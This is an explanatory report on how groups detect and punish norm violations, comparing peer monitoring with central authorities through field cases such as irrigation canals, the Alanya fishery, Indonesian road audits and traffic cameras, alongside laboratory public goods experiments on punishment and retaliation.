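# Central authorities and peer monitoring: who detects norm violations and who can punish them

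## What is the trade-off between force and detection?

Norm enforcement means finding out who breaks a group's rules and punishing them. Sometimes the people who live under a rule do this themselves, as neighbours, workmates or fishers in the same bay might, and sometimes a separate body does it, such as a police force backed by courts. Economists, anthropologists and political scientists have studied both arrangements. A recurring idea in their work is that neighbours see much of one another's conduct but run a risk when they punish it, while a state can punish almost anyone safely but its officials see little of what people do from day to day.

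### A canal, an absent farmer and a broken gate

Suppose a hundred farming households draw water from one canal. It silts up every winter, so each household owes two days of digging in spring. According to *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems* (1989), which draws on 47 case studies, most irrigation systems deteriorate fast unless the farmers find ways to coordinate both this kind of joint work and how they share the water.

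A *norm violation* is conduct that breaks a rule the group expects its members to follow, whether or not the rule is law. An *everyday violation* is frequent but does little harm each time. For example, if one farmer stays at home on the days when households dig out their shared canal, ninety-nine households can clear it nearly as well as a hundred. A *serious offence* is rare and very harmful. If a farmer smashes the sluice gate at night because it limits the flow to his fields, a whole stretch of fields may go dry.

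The absent farmer is also *free-riding*, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. The water runs past his land whether he dug or not. If every other household reasoned the same way, nobody would dig.

To stop this, the village first needs *detection*, which means finding out that a violation happened and who did it. This is easy for the digging, since everyone on the bank can see who is missing. Then somebody has to act. A neighbour might refuse to lend the absent farmer a pump, or block his ditch for a day. This is *peer punishment*, which individual members impose on one another at some loss to themselves. They lose time, sour a friendship and risk *retaliation*, which is harm done to someone because they punished (experimenters also call it counter-punishment). A man who smashes gates at night may well smash the fence of whoever names him. Retaliation can also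 be much more serious. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) cites accounts of societies with weak or absent states, such as Lewis's study of Somalia, in which small transgressions set off major feuds.

Punishing a violator burdens the punisher but benefits the whole village, so each neighbour has a reason to wait for somebody else to do it. Theorists call leaving punishment to others in this way *second-order free-riding*.

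The farmers could instead hire a canal guard. This is *delegated punishment*, in which one appointed or funded body punishes on the group's behalf. Experimenters call it *pool punishment* if the group pays in advance. Or the farmers could turn to the police, who act for a *central authority*, a body with recognised power to punish anyone in a society. The police have more *force* than a neighbour. Force here means the size of the penalty an enforcer can impose without suffering effective retaliation, so an armed neighbour has little force if the person he punishes has armed relatives.

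The *expected sanction* combines detection and force: it is the probability that an enforcer detects and punishes a violator, multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose a guard can fine a household 100 coins for missing the digging but catches only one absentee in fifty. The expected sanction is 2 coins. Neighbours who can impose only 5 coins' worth of trouble, but who notice and act nine times in ten, produce an expected sanction of 4.5 coins, so they deter this violation more than the guard does. A village can also use *graduated sanctions*, which start small and rise with repetition or seriousness, such as a scolding for the first missed day, a fine for the second and a lost water turn for the third.

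### One round of a public goods game

Experimenters reproduce the digging problem with a *public goods game*. Each player receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put in a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran the game with groups of four. Every player got 20 tokens a round, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, equivalent to multiplying the pot by 1.6 before sharing it.

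A player who puts a token in the pot therefore gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so someone who cares only about money keeps the token, whatever the others do. The group gets 1.6 in total from each token contributed.

Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage. The players saw what each member had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from the round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and the price climbed from there, to 30 tokens for the maximum of ten points. With these rules one round can go as follows:

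| What the players do | Free-rider earns | Each contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | – | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | – | 80 |
| Three contribute 20, one keeps everything | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| Same, and each contributor assigns the free-rider one point | 30.8 | 23 | 99.8 |

Without punishment, the free-rider gains 12 tokens by keeping his money (44 instead of 32). Three punishment points take 13.2 tokens from him and leave him worse off than if he had contributed, but two points would leave him with 35.2, still more than 32. So the third contributor's single token decides whether free-riding pays. Yet in a one-off encounter that contributor earns more by keeping the token (24 instead of 23), which is second-order free-riding.

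Many people pay the token anyway. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, between 53 and 75 percent of subjects contributed nothing by the final period without punishment. When punishment was available and the same four people stayed together, 82.5 percent contributed everything in the final period.

The last row of the table also shows a drawback of punishment, which destroyed about 16 tokens in that round. The group gets these back only if contributions rise enough afterwards, and often they do not. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) covers 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had but lowered group earnings on average, though in some versions it raised earnings a good deal.

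Fehr and Gächter's laboratory groups differed from the canal in two ways. Players saw everyone's exact contribution on screen, so detecting free-riders took no effort and was always accurate. They also learned how many punishment points they had received in total but not who had assigned them, so nobody could retaliate against a particular punisher. The experiment is good evidence that people will pay to punish free-riders, but it doesn't show how many would do so if a neighbour could take revenge.

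### The claim as Vilela Mendes put it

In *Network Dependence of Strong Reciprocity*, Vilela Mendes (2004) describes how the ability to detect norm violations can become separated from the force needed to punish them. The paper studies strong reciprocity, the readiness to punish norm violators at one's own cost without expecting personal gain. In small hunter-gatherer bands, everybody can watch everybody, but when the same people live in a much larger society, monitoring falls to the violator's neighbours. Vilela Mendes argues that punishment takes enough force to make the penalty effective and protect the punisher from direct retaliation, and that this is one of the reasons for creating central authorities.

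He then argued that such authorities are "at times quite ineffective at monitoring" and that they help more with controlling serious offences than with the day-to-day monitoring of contributions to public goods. He concluded that control by neighbours must still matter in a large society.

The paper assumes what this passage says and does not test it. Vilela Mendes gave no data for the two sentences on authorities, and the model that follows contains no authority. Instead, neighbours punish violators, and only when at least two of them agree. Two decades later, in *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises*, Vilela Mendes (2025) repeated the point about force and included authorities in the model, where they can rescue a group from free-riders but can also ruin it by growing too numerous.

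The 2004 claim would be false without the qualifier "at times", because how much an authority sees depends on the kind of violation and on the instruments it has. An authority with a meter on every sluice gate, for example, would know more about water theft than any farmer on the canal. "One of the reasons" is a hedge too. In the 2025 paper, Vilela Mendes also connected the rise of rulers with new security needs and with wars between city states.

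Besides the two points about force and monitoring, his split between serious and everyday violations requires serious offences to be easier for an outsider to discover, more dangerous for a neighbour to punish, or both. The smashed gate meets both conditions, because the damage is still there when an officer comes to look and the man who did it is dangerous to confront alone. But a farmer who buries a pipe and steals a fifth of the canal's water for ten years has also committed a serious offence, and neither the police nor the neighbours may ever notice.

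### Four tasks instead of one choice

Talk of "central" and "local" enforcement suggests a single dial. But enforcing a rule involves at least four tasks:

1. Seeing the act, and who did it.
2. Judging it. The farmer who missed the digging may have been ill, or may have sent a cousin.
3. Imposing the penalty.
4. Surviving the response, that is, withstanding or preventing retaliation.

In pure peer punishment, the same neighbour does all four tasks. Police and courts already divide them, since an officer collects the evidence and a judge weighs it. A society can also split the tasks between neighbours and a central authority. If each task could go to either, there would be sixteen possible arrangements, only two of which are wholly local or wholly central.

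The fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, divides tasks among several parties. Ostrom (1990) describes it in *Reflections on the Commons*, drawing on research by Fikret Berkes. About a hundred fishers worked the inshore waters, and by the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. After a decade of trial and error, they settled on a rotation. Each September they list the fishing sites and draw lots for them. Every boat then moves one site east each day until January, and one site west each day after that.

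Under this rule, anyone who sneaks to a good site on the wrong day is certain to meet the fisher whose turn it is, so detecting the violation takes no extra effort. The fishers enforce the rule themselves, physically if necessary, and support whoever is defending a turn because each will need the same support another day. This accomplishes much of the fourth task. The fishers used the local coffeehouse to settle the few infractions that came up.

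The state also has a limited role. Every fisher endorses the list of sites, and the fishers deposit it with the mayor and the local gendarme, who does not patrol the fishing grounds. National legislation gives cooperatives like theirs jurisdiction over local arrangements. Ostrom credited this official acceptance with making the rules more legitimate.

The four tasks can be separated, but they affect one another. A farmer who reports the gate-smasher to the police has done only the first task and may still face the fourth, if the gate-smasher learns who talked. Having a central authority impose the penalty removes the danger for the punisher but not for the witness. An authority also faces its own version of the second-order problem, because its staff need a reason to do the work. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, enforcers bear the cost of punishing only because cooperation would collapse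 if they didn't.

### Hobbes and Ostrom

The older debate mostly treats detecting violations and punishing them as a single task. In *Leviathan* (1651) the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people keep their agreements only when a visible power makes them afraid to break them; covenants without the sword, he wrote, "are but words". Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, traces to Hobbes the view that self-seeking citizens and officials will not supply enough peace, security and other public goods unless a hierarchical government compels them. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, most social scientists since Hobbes and the sociologist Max Weber have regarded specialised enforcers as desirable and inevitable. In the 1970s writers on the environment, including Garrett Hardin and William Ophuls, extended the argument to pastures and fisheries and called for a Leviathan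 to govern them.

Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, is the best-known critic of that conclusion. Her objection was chiefly about detection. She argued that the case for central control assumes an agency that knows how many animals a meadow can feed, watches every herder at no cost and never punishes the wrong one. A real agency has to hire monitors and make sure they do their job. Herders who use the same meadow year after year already watch each other and have an interest in reporting a breach.

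Experiments supported the same conclusion. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) challenged the assumption that people cannot make credible commitments without an external enforcer. In its experiments, groups who shared a resource had the chance to talk and to punish one another, and the paper concluded that self-governance is possible.

In Ostrom's alternative to central control, the herders write their own contract, watch each other, and pay an outside enforcer, such as a court or a private arbitrator, to uphold what they agreed. Of the four tasks, the herders keep the first and hand over much of the rest. Ostrom said this was no panacea, because the herders can misjudge what the meadow will bear, their monitoring can break down, and the enforcer may be unable to deliver what it promised.

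## Why do neighbours see what an authority misses?

In practice, agencies miss violations partly because inspections cost money. Farmers and fishers notice one another's lapses while they work, but an official has to travel to the site and sees only what happens during the visit.

### How rarely officials look

Even a rich state like the United States audits few tax returns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. It processed 271.4 million returns and other forms that year, according to its *SOI Tax Stats*. Using the agency's data, the website Big Ideas for Small Business reports that by the end of that year the IRS had examined 0.36 percent of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, or about one in 280. The number of audits also depends on the agency's budget. CFO Brew's *IRS audit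 revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports a Treasury watchdog's finding that new audits of individuals fell by 30 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, when the agency lost many of its staff.

Someone who works next to an unguarded saw sees it every shift, but a government inspector may not visit for years. *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* (Gaulin, 2026) cites figures from the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions that wants more inspectors. According to these figures, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts have 1,651 inspectors for 12 million workplaces, and federal OSHA would need 191 years to inspect every workplace in its jurisdiction once. Inspectorates don't visit workplaces in strict rotation, so a foundry will probably be inspected sooner than an accountant's office.

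*Peers or Police?* (DeAngelo and Gee, 2018) cites a comparison by Karstedt-Henke (1991) of how much juvenile crime different groups detect. For every crime that the police detected, parents detected at least four similar ones, teachers two and friends more than five. These ratios cover only offences that someone noticed, and they don't show whether anyone acted on them. DeAngelo and Gee cite them as an example of peers being just as effective as a central authority, but detection ratios alone can't support that claim.

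Inspectors are also scarce because the people they would catch help decide how many there are. DeAngelo and Gee point out that tax evaders don't want to fund the agency that would expose them but are happy to report others. Free-riders in their laboratory game behaved similarly.

### Small lapses, excuses and hiding places

An inspection costs a lot compared with most everyday violations. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) put the cost of one government audit of a village road project in Indonesia at $335, when a typical villager in the area spent about $15 a month. Audits were worthwhile there because the average project cost nearly $8,900 and an audit reduced theft by an estimated $468. Nobody would spend a comparable sum to learn whether one household skipped two days of work on the canal.

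An authority that spends its budget sensibly checks most often where the most is at stake. For tax year 2021, the IRS examined 6.6 percent of people reporting incomes of $10 million or more, 3.9 percent of those reporting between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9 percent of those reporting between $1 million and $5 million. Most small lapses go unseen because finding them would cost more than the lapses themselves.

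Even when officials see something, they may find it hard to interpret. A neighbour knows that an absent farmer has been in bed for a week, or that he also claimed to be ill last spring and spent the afternoon at the market, while an officer knows only that a name is missing from a list. Officials without that background tend to rely on paperwork, as Olken's auditors did. They reported at least one fault in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most faults were procedural. Half the villages kept their daily expenditure ledger incorrectly, and 38 percent had not followed the rules for tendering. In one case the auditors could not verify the purchase of 300 sacks of cement because there was no receipt. The village may have bought the cement and lost the receipt, and the man who mixed the cement would know if it had arrived.

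When Olken compared the audits with his own engineers' measurements, villages with better administrative scores had less money missing. The paperwork therefore offered some clue, but messy records are poor evidence in court.

People also prepare for officials. A driver brakes at the sight of a patrol car, and an employer who knows the date of an inspection can tidy up the day before. Hiding from neighbours is harder because they are there every day. The evidence that people hide more from officials is mostly indirect, though. Olken's auditors examined accounts and construction but not whom the project employed. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, a large difference given that only 30 percent of all households got any. Olken suspected that officials had replaced theft with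 nepotism, though he acknowledged that they might have hired relatives because they were better workers. In either case, villagers could see that the project employed the head's relatives, but an auditor could not learn this from receipts.

### Who noticed theft from village roads in Java

Neighbours find it harder to spot theft from a road project than skipped canal work. Olken studied whether neighbours or government auditors would do more to prevent such theft. He worked with a national programme that gave villages money to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. In each village, an elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for its spending at open meetings.

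In 2003 and 2004, Olken randomly assigned two kinds of monitoring across 608 villages. In 283 of them, the project team learned before construction started that the government's audit agency would certainly inspect the project and read out its findings at a village meeting. In the others, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 percent.

Olken separately strengthened the villagers' own monitoring in about two-thirds of the villages. Javanese villagers think it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, and the village head normally decides whom to invite, so Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations per meeting. In half of these villages, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation, in case people feared retaliation from the village elite. Villagers returned the forms to sealed boxes, and a member of the research team read out a summary at the meeting.

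Measuring the theft took more work than either treatment. Engineers dug ten core samples out of each finished road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken used these data to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the gap between that estimate and the team's accounts as missing money. Some material is lost without theft, such as sand that blows off a truck, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much loss to allow for.

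The table gives the percentage of spending that was missing, first in villages without the treatment and then in villages with it.

| Treatment | Whole road | Materials | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7 → 19.2 | 24.0 → 16.2 | 31.2 → 23.1 |
| Invitations | 25.2 → 23.0 | 20.9 → 22.1 | 36.9 → 18.0 |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2 → 22.8 | 20.9 → 18.0 | 36.9 → 26.7 |

Audits cut the missing money by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third. The estimate ranges from roughly five to nine points, depending on the statistical method and on whether it includes culverts and retaining walls. Invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, and almost all the newcomers were ordinary villagers, but the total effect of participation on missing money was too small to distinguish from zero. Invitations halved the theft of wages but did not reduce the theft of materials,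 and materials made up about two-thirds of what the roads cost.

Olken attributes the difference to free-riding. A labourer whose wages the team has pocketed can get them back by speaking up. Thicker gravel benefits all 2,500 or so adults in the village, so each of them can leave the complaint to somebody else.

A simpler explanation is that villagers couldn't see how much rock was in the road. Olken doubted this because villagers' suspicions about their own project rose with overpricing of materials but not with missing wages, which suggested that they knew more about materials. I don't think that settles it, because their suspicions didn't rise with missing quantities either, and the teams stole mainly through quantities. Prices in the accounts were almost exactly right, since the price of a truckload of gravel is easy to check. The teams instead claimed truckloads that never arrived, and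 proving that took a core sample. The villagers may well have lacked both the motive and the means to check.

The success of villagers' monitoring also depended on who handed out the comment forms. Forms that schoolchildren carried home cut missing money by five to nine percentage points, but forms handed out by the heads of neighbourhood associations had no effect. The comments on the heads' forms were more favourable even though more money was missing, apparently because the heads had given them to people who liked the project.

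Olken's result is an exception to the rule that neighbours see more. The violation was large, but the evidence was under the road surface or in a ledger, and the loss was spread across so many people that hardly anyone had a reason to look. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because audits went from rare to certain, while the invitations added people to meetings that the programme already required. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a reanalysis also called *Monitoring Corruption*, found that participation greatly reduced missing money in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared where an audit was under way. Averaging over both groups would then understate what villagers can do on their own.

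The auditors did not catch everything. Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money was still missing, and the auditors rarely had evidence strong enough for a prosecution.

### When neighbours stop looking

Neighbours have an advantage only where people know one another and keep meeting. A motorist who sees the driver in the next lane typing on a phone doesn't know who it is and will probably never see the car again. DeAngelo and Gee note that people detect violations only by peers they deal with directly, such as the sellers they buy from on eBay, and may learn nothing about everyone else. Neighbours also miss what happens while they are away, such as a loud party held when they were out of town.

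High turnover weakens monitoring for similar reasons. A tenant who is leaving in a month has little to gain from better behaviour in the building and may not even know who lives there. Olken found a related pattern in villages where more of the road workers came from outside. Invitations to meetings did less to stop wage theft there, since outsiders could not attend. He called this result speculative because villages that relied more on outside labour might also have differed in other ways.

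Ties to an offender often give neighbours a better view of the violation. About 30 percent of the people in Olken's household survey had a relative in the village government, and 6 percent were related to the head of the road project. In Karstedt-Henke's comparison, friends noticed the most juvenile crime, but they also have the strongest reason to keep quiet. When relatives or friends keep quiet, what they have detected stays within the family or circle of friends.

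### Satellites and cameras

Neighbours see little in forests with few people around and on roads full of strangers, but an authority can now monitor both automatically. Monitoring of the Brazilian Amazon used to rely entirely on people reporting threatened areas, according to *DETERing Illegal Deforestation in the Amazon* by Assunção, Gandour and Rocha. In the 2000s the government introduced DETER, which compared satellite images at 15-day intervals and issued alerts about new clearings so that environmental officers knew where to go.

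The effect of satellite monitoring and enforcement is hard to measure because officers go where the cutting is worst, so a plain comparison would make them look like its cause. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses cloud cover to get around this problem. Clouds hide clearings from the satellite, so fewer officers visit the areas beneath them, for reasons unrelated to how much illegal cutting happens there. The paper finds that monitoring and enforcement curbed deforestation. The method would fail if cloudy weather affected logging in some other way, for instance if rain kept machinery off the tracks, but the result held up under several robustness checks.

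The Climate Policy Initiative's *DETERring Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (2013) made an early estimate that the policy had saved 59,500 square kilometres of forest from 2007 through 2011. Loggers and farmers cleared 41,500 square kilometres in those years, 59 percent less than the study estimated they would have cleared without the policy.

A satellite image shows that trees have gone, but not who felled them or whether that person had a licence. Somebody still has to travel there to impose the penalty. The cloud method depends on these visits, since it measures what happens when officers don't go.

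Road cameras come closer to catching the offender, because they can photograph a number plate. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), an audit by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) in Australia, follows one programme from photograph to fine. Cameras on trailers photograph every passing vehicle, and image-recognition software picks out people who seem to be holding a phone or wearing a seatbelt improperly. Between July 2023 and September 2025 the cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles, far more than any police force could stop.

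Most of the images the software picked out did not show a provable offence. Out of every 1,000 vehicles, it passed 147 images to human reviewers. The reviewers passed 7 to the police, who issued 6 fines. At that rate, people had to look at about 4.6 million images over the whole period. Two staff members independently judge each image that passes the early checks, and the police make the final decision. The contractor gave the auditors a picture of a wallet as an example of something a reviewer could mistake for a phone.

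The software applies built-in rules and is a much simpler kind of AI than the models behind today's chatbots, so its false alarms are weak evidence of what a newer system could do. In Queensland the cameras made more than 208 million assessments in 2024, according to the motoring site WhichCar, and people reviewed about 137,000 cases, which led to 114,000 fines. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports a 98 percent reduction in human review. That would leave more than 4 million cases for people to review, so the 137,000 may count only the cases that reached a late stage.

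An authority that buys this kind of detection also has to watch the people who run it. Ostrom raised the same problem about hired monitors. VAGO found that Victoria's justice department relied on some of the contractor's own performance data without verifying them, and that both the department and the contractor had kept images longer than the regulations allow. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the state's transport department had governance arrangements for its camera programme but none across the department for overseeing the ethical risks of AI.

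It is less clear whether drivers behave better. In Victoria, the share of road users breaking the phone and seatbelt rules fell by about a third in two years, from 0.69 percent in July to September 2023 to 0.47 percent in the same months of 2025. Under the business case, it was supposed to halve roughly every 12 months. In surveys in both 2022 and 2024, 52 percent of respondents admitted using a phone while driving. The survey figure is much higher because it covers whatever people remember doing, while a camera catches only one instant of a journey that a passenger would see in full.

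The department also could not tell the auditors whether the cameras had reduced crashes or deaths, because it had collected no baseline data on crashes linked to phones and seatbelts. The first phase of an independent evaluation found that the cameras catch many offences but do less to change an offender's behaviour than a fine from a police officer or an appearance in court.

An authority is also limited by its staff. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS sent about 3.2 million notices to individuals who had not filed a return, after sending none in 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. New audits of individuals fell by 30 percent in fiscal year 2025. A computer can identify people who haven't filed, but an auditor still needs time to go through the books to work out what a self-employed builder earned in cash.

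## Why do neighbours hold back from punishing serious offences?

A neighbour who sees a serious violation may hold back because the offender could be dangerous to confront. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) tested whether people punish worse violations more. They did this in the two largest railway stations in Cologne, where strangers would probably never meet again.

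### A coffee cup and a bag of rubbish

In May 2015, actors threw litter on the platform in front of passengers standing alone. Some threw an empty coffee cup, and others threw a large paper bag of rubbish with the same cup in it. A colleague a few metres away noted whether the passenger told the actor off or asked her to pick up the litter. In half the trials, the actor also dropped a pack of books 10 to 15 seconds later, apparently by accident, so the passenger could punish her by not helping. The teams recorded the reactions of 404 passengers.

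| What the passenger did | After the cup | After the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Confronted the actor (all trials) | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Confronted her when she dropped no books | 18.6% | 21.0% |
| Confronted her when she dropped books | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| Helped her pick up the books | 13.0% | 11.8% |

Passengers confronted the woman who threw the bag no more often, and no more harshly, than the one who threw the cup. In laboratory public goods games, by contrast, players spend more than twice as much on punishing large shortfalls in contributions as on punishing small ones. From this, Balafoutas and colleagues calculated that about 58 percent of passengers might confront the woman with the bag, against 26 percent for the cup. Their sample was large enough to detect a gap of that size, but it could have missed a small one.

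In two surveys at the same stations, with 510 and 324 respondents, passengers said that the bag would bother them more than the cup and that the woman who threw the bag deserved a stronger reprimand. But many were afraid to deliver one. Among respondents who disliked the littering but would not have said anything, 53.7 percent gave fear of retaliation as their reason with the cup and 67 percent with the bag. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that a worse violation marks the violator as someone who cares little about others and is more likely to retaliate. The difference between the two percentages only just reached statistical significance, and it is based on what people said they would do.

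The results for the books reflect a limit on how much help strangers can withhold, rather than fear. Someone who already refuses to help over a coffee cup has no further help to withhold over a bag. In an earlier experiment at the same location, 42.9 percent of passengers helped a woman who had not littered. Compared with that rate, throwing a cup removed most of the help, and throwing a bag removed hardly any more. Among survey respondents who would refuse to help at least one of the two women, 90.3 percent would refuse both.

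In this report's terms, both violations were everyday ones, and nobody on the platform was in much danger. Applying the result to a man who smashes sluice gates is an extrapolation, although his neighbours would have much more reason to be afraid. The experiment also shows only that people punish worse violations no more than milder ones, not that they punish them less.

### What people do about those they know

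Neighbours, relatives and colleagues have to keep dealing with one another after a confrontation. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected 1,507 reports over two weeks from 257 Dutch adults about behaviour they had considered immoral or improper. Participants told someone else about the behaviour in 44 percent of cases, confronted the offender in 35 percent and avoided the offender in 35 percent, sometimes doing more than one of these. When they were present at the violation, they confronted the offender about as often as they told someone else.

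The worse participants judged a violation to be, the more likely they were to gossip about the offender or avoid them, and the less likely to confront them. The change in confrontation was the smallest of the three. Molho and colleagues also asked participants how much they had felt like yelling at the offender or physically stopping them. These urges grew with the severity of the violation, even though actual confrontation became rarer.

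The relationship with power was clearer. Participants with more power than the offender confronted them more often, while those with less power gossiped about and avoided them. A manager can reprimand a clerk for padding his expenses, but a clerk who catches the manager doing the same will probably tell a colleague instead.

Participants also weighed what they stood to gain. The odds that they would confront the offender were almost three times as high when they were the victims as when they had only watched. Olken found something similar in Java, where invitations to village meetings reduced theft of labourers' wages but not of road materials. So a bystander may hold back from punishing a serious offence, even without being afraid, because somebody else was the victim. The diaries can't fully separate these motives because they record what people did, but not what they would have done if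 the offender had been weaker.

### Retaliation in the laboratory

Fehr and Gächter's players could not tell who had punished them. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a third stage to their game, in which players learned how many punishment points each of the others had given them and could pay to punish them back. In the sessions where groups were reshuffled every round, players retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments. About two-thirds of these retaliations were at least as heavy as the original punishment.

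These players contributed an average of 3.59 of their 20 tokens without punishment. Nikiforakis gave the average with punishment and retaliation as 3.77, although the three session averages he listed give a mean of about 5.0. Either figure is less than half of the 10.4 tokens that different players contributed when punishers were safe from retaliation. In the published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), he reported that the possibility of retaliation made cooperators less willing to punish free-riders, and that groups ended up with less money than if nobody had been able to punish.

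A second round of punishment could also help, because players can use it against those who left the punishing to others. In *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) separated this effect from revenge by controlling what players knew. They put 120 students in Rennes into groups of four that stayed together for 20 periods. Six groups played each version of the experiment.

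| What players learned before they could punish again | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (only one round of punishment) | 15.5 |
| Who had punished the others, but not who had punished them | 16.2 |
| Who had punished them, but not who had punished the others | 7.2 |
| Who had punished whom | 10.6 |
| Who had punished whom, with five rounds of punishment | 9.9 |

When players could identify only their own punishers, contributions fell by more than half. Earnings averaged 19.94 tokens a period, about the same as if nobody had ever contributed or punished. Players did punish those who had failed to punish free-riders, but this did not raise contributions by a statistically significant amount. Second-order free-riding can therefore be punished in principle, but revenge did more harm than that punishment could offset.

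Contributions varied widely among the six groups in which players knew only their own punishers, with one group averaging 16 tokens and two averaging about 2. Hiding punishers' names did not fully protect them. Players who did not know who had punished them tended to retaliate against whoever had punished others heavily. Someone who smashed a gate and cannot find out who reported him might likewise target a neighbour known for complaining.

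### Feuds, and the price of avoiding them

In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let players continue each round of punishment and revenge for as long as they wanted. Feuds seldom broke out because players anticipated and avoided them, largely by leaving free-riders alone. When a quarrel could carry over from one period to the next, players punished free-riders much less, and cooperation and earnings gradually declined. The absence of feuds in a village may therefore mean that people get on, or that they are afraid to confront offenders.

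*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports a milder result from a longer experiment, which ran for 30 periods with ten groups of four in each version. Players contributed 5.2 tokens without punishment, 13.5 when punishers were anonymous and 12.6 when anyone could retaliate, so the threat of revenge did not destroy cooperation. In the second half, however, players earned 27.7 tokens a period with anonymous punishment and only 24.3 when anyone could retaliate, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 22.7 earned without punishment.

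Continued punishment used up most of the gains from cooperation, and much of it took place in two feuding groups. Punishment was also stronger in the longer experiment, where each token a punisher spent took three from the target instead of two. This may be why free-riders still gave in.

Whether a punishment starts a feud depends partly on whether the target accepts the rule. In *Normative Conflict & Feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening found that punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation when players could reasonably disagree about what each of them owed. On the canal, a household with a tiny plot may think it owes one day of digging while its neighbours insist on two. If they block its ditch, it will feel wronged. Hopfensitz and Reuben (2005) found that anger drives people to retaliate, while guilt restrains them and makes them cooperate more afterwards. But people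 rarely feel guilty about breaking a rule they never accepted.

Talking can help for the same reason. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (2016) reports an experiment with 192 students in Valencia. Some could send a message with a punishment, for example to say how much a player should contribute and why. Others had to write something to anyone they retaliated against. Either kind of message raised contributions and earnings, and cooperation was no lower than in earlier experiments without retaliation. So retaliation does most harm when punishment comes without explanation, which is the case in most laboratory games but seldom between neighbours.

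Discussion among punishers seems to help less. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), some players made decisions in teams of three after talking them over. When retaliation was possible, punishment had only modest benefits for both teams and individuals.

### Punishing people who did nothing wrong

Some players punish people who have contributed more than they have. Experimenters call this *antisocial punishment*. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with students in 16 cities. When players could punish one another, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Raihani and Bshary (2019) report in their review, *Punishment*, that players in some societies punished cooperators as often, or almost as often, as free-riders,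 and that antisocial punishment was more common in countries with lower incomes and weaker norms of civic cooperation.

Much antisocial punishment, in which free-riders punish cooperators, may be retaliation in advance. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) gave players many rounds of punishment and found no antisocial punishment in the first round. The usual game has only one round of punishment, so a free-rider who expects cooperators to punish him has to punish them at the same time or not at all. With more rounds to come, he can wait to see whether they punish him.

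Raihani and Bshary favour another explanation, that people punish partly to get ahead of others. Antisocial punishment almost disappears when each token spent on punishment takes only one token from the target, which leaves the gap between the two players unchanged. The explanations are compatible, since a free-rider may both fear a cooperator and want to get ahead of him.

A person who keeps the rules and is known to care about them can become a target before punishing anybody. Raihani and Bshary report that most studies found that people dislike those who do punish, perhaps because they suspect punishers of acting out of self-interest.

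### Gossip, avoidance and ostracism

People who are afraid to confront an offender can punish him in safer ways. *Gossip* damages his reputation in his absence, and he may never learn who started it. *Avoidance* means keeping away from him, which deprives him of help or company. *Ostracism* is avoidance by the whole group, and it can go as far as expelling him. When a whole group refuses to lend a farmer a pump, he cannot blame anyone in particular.

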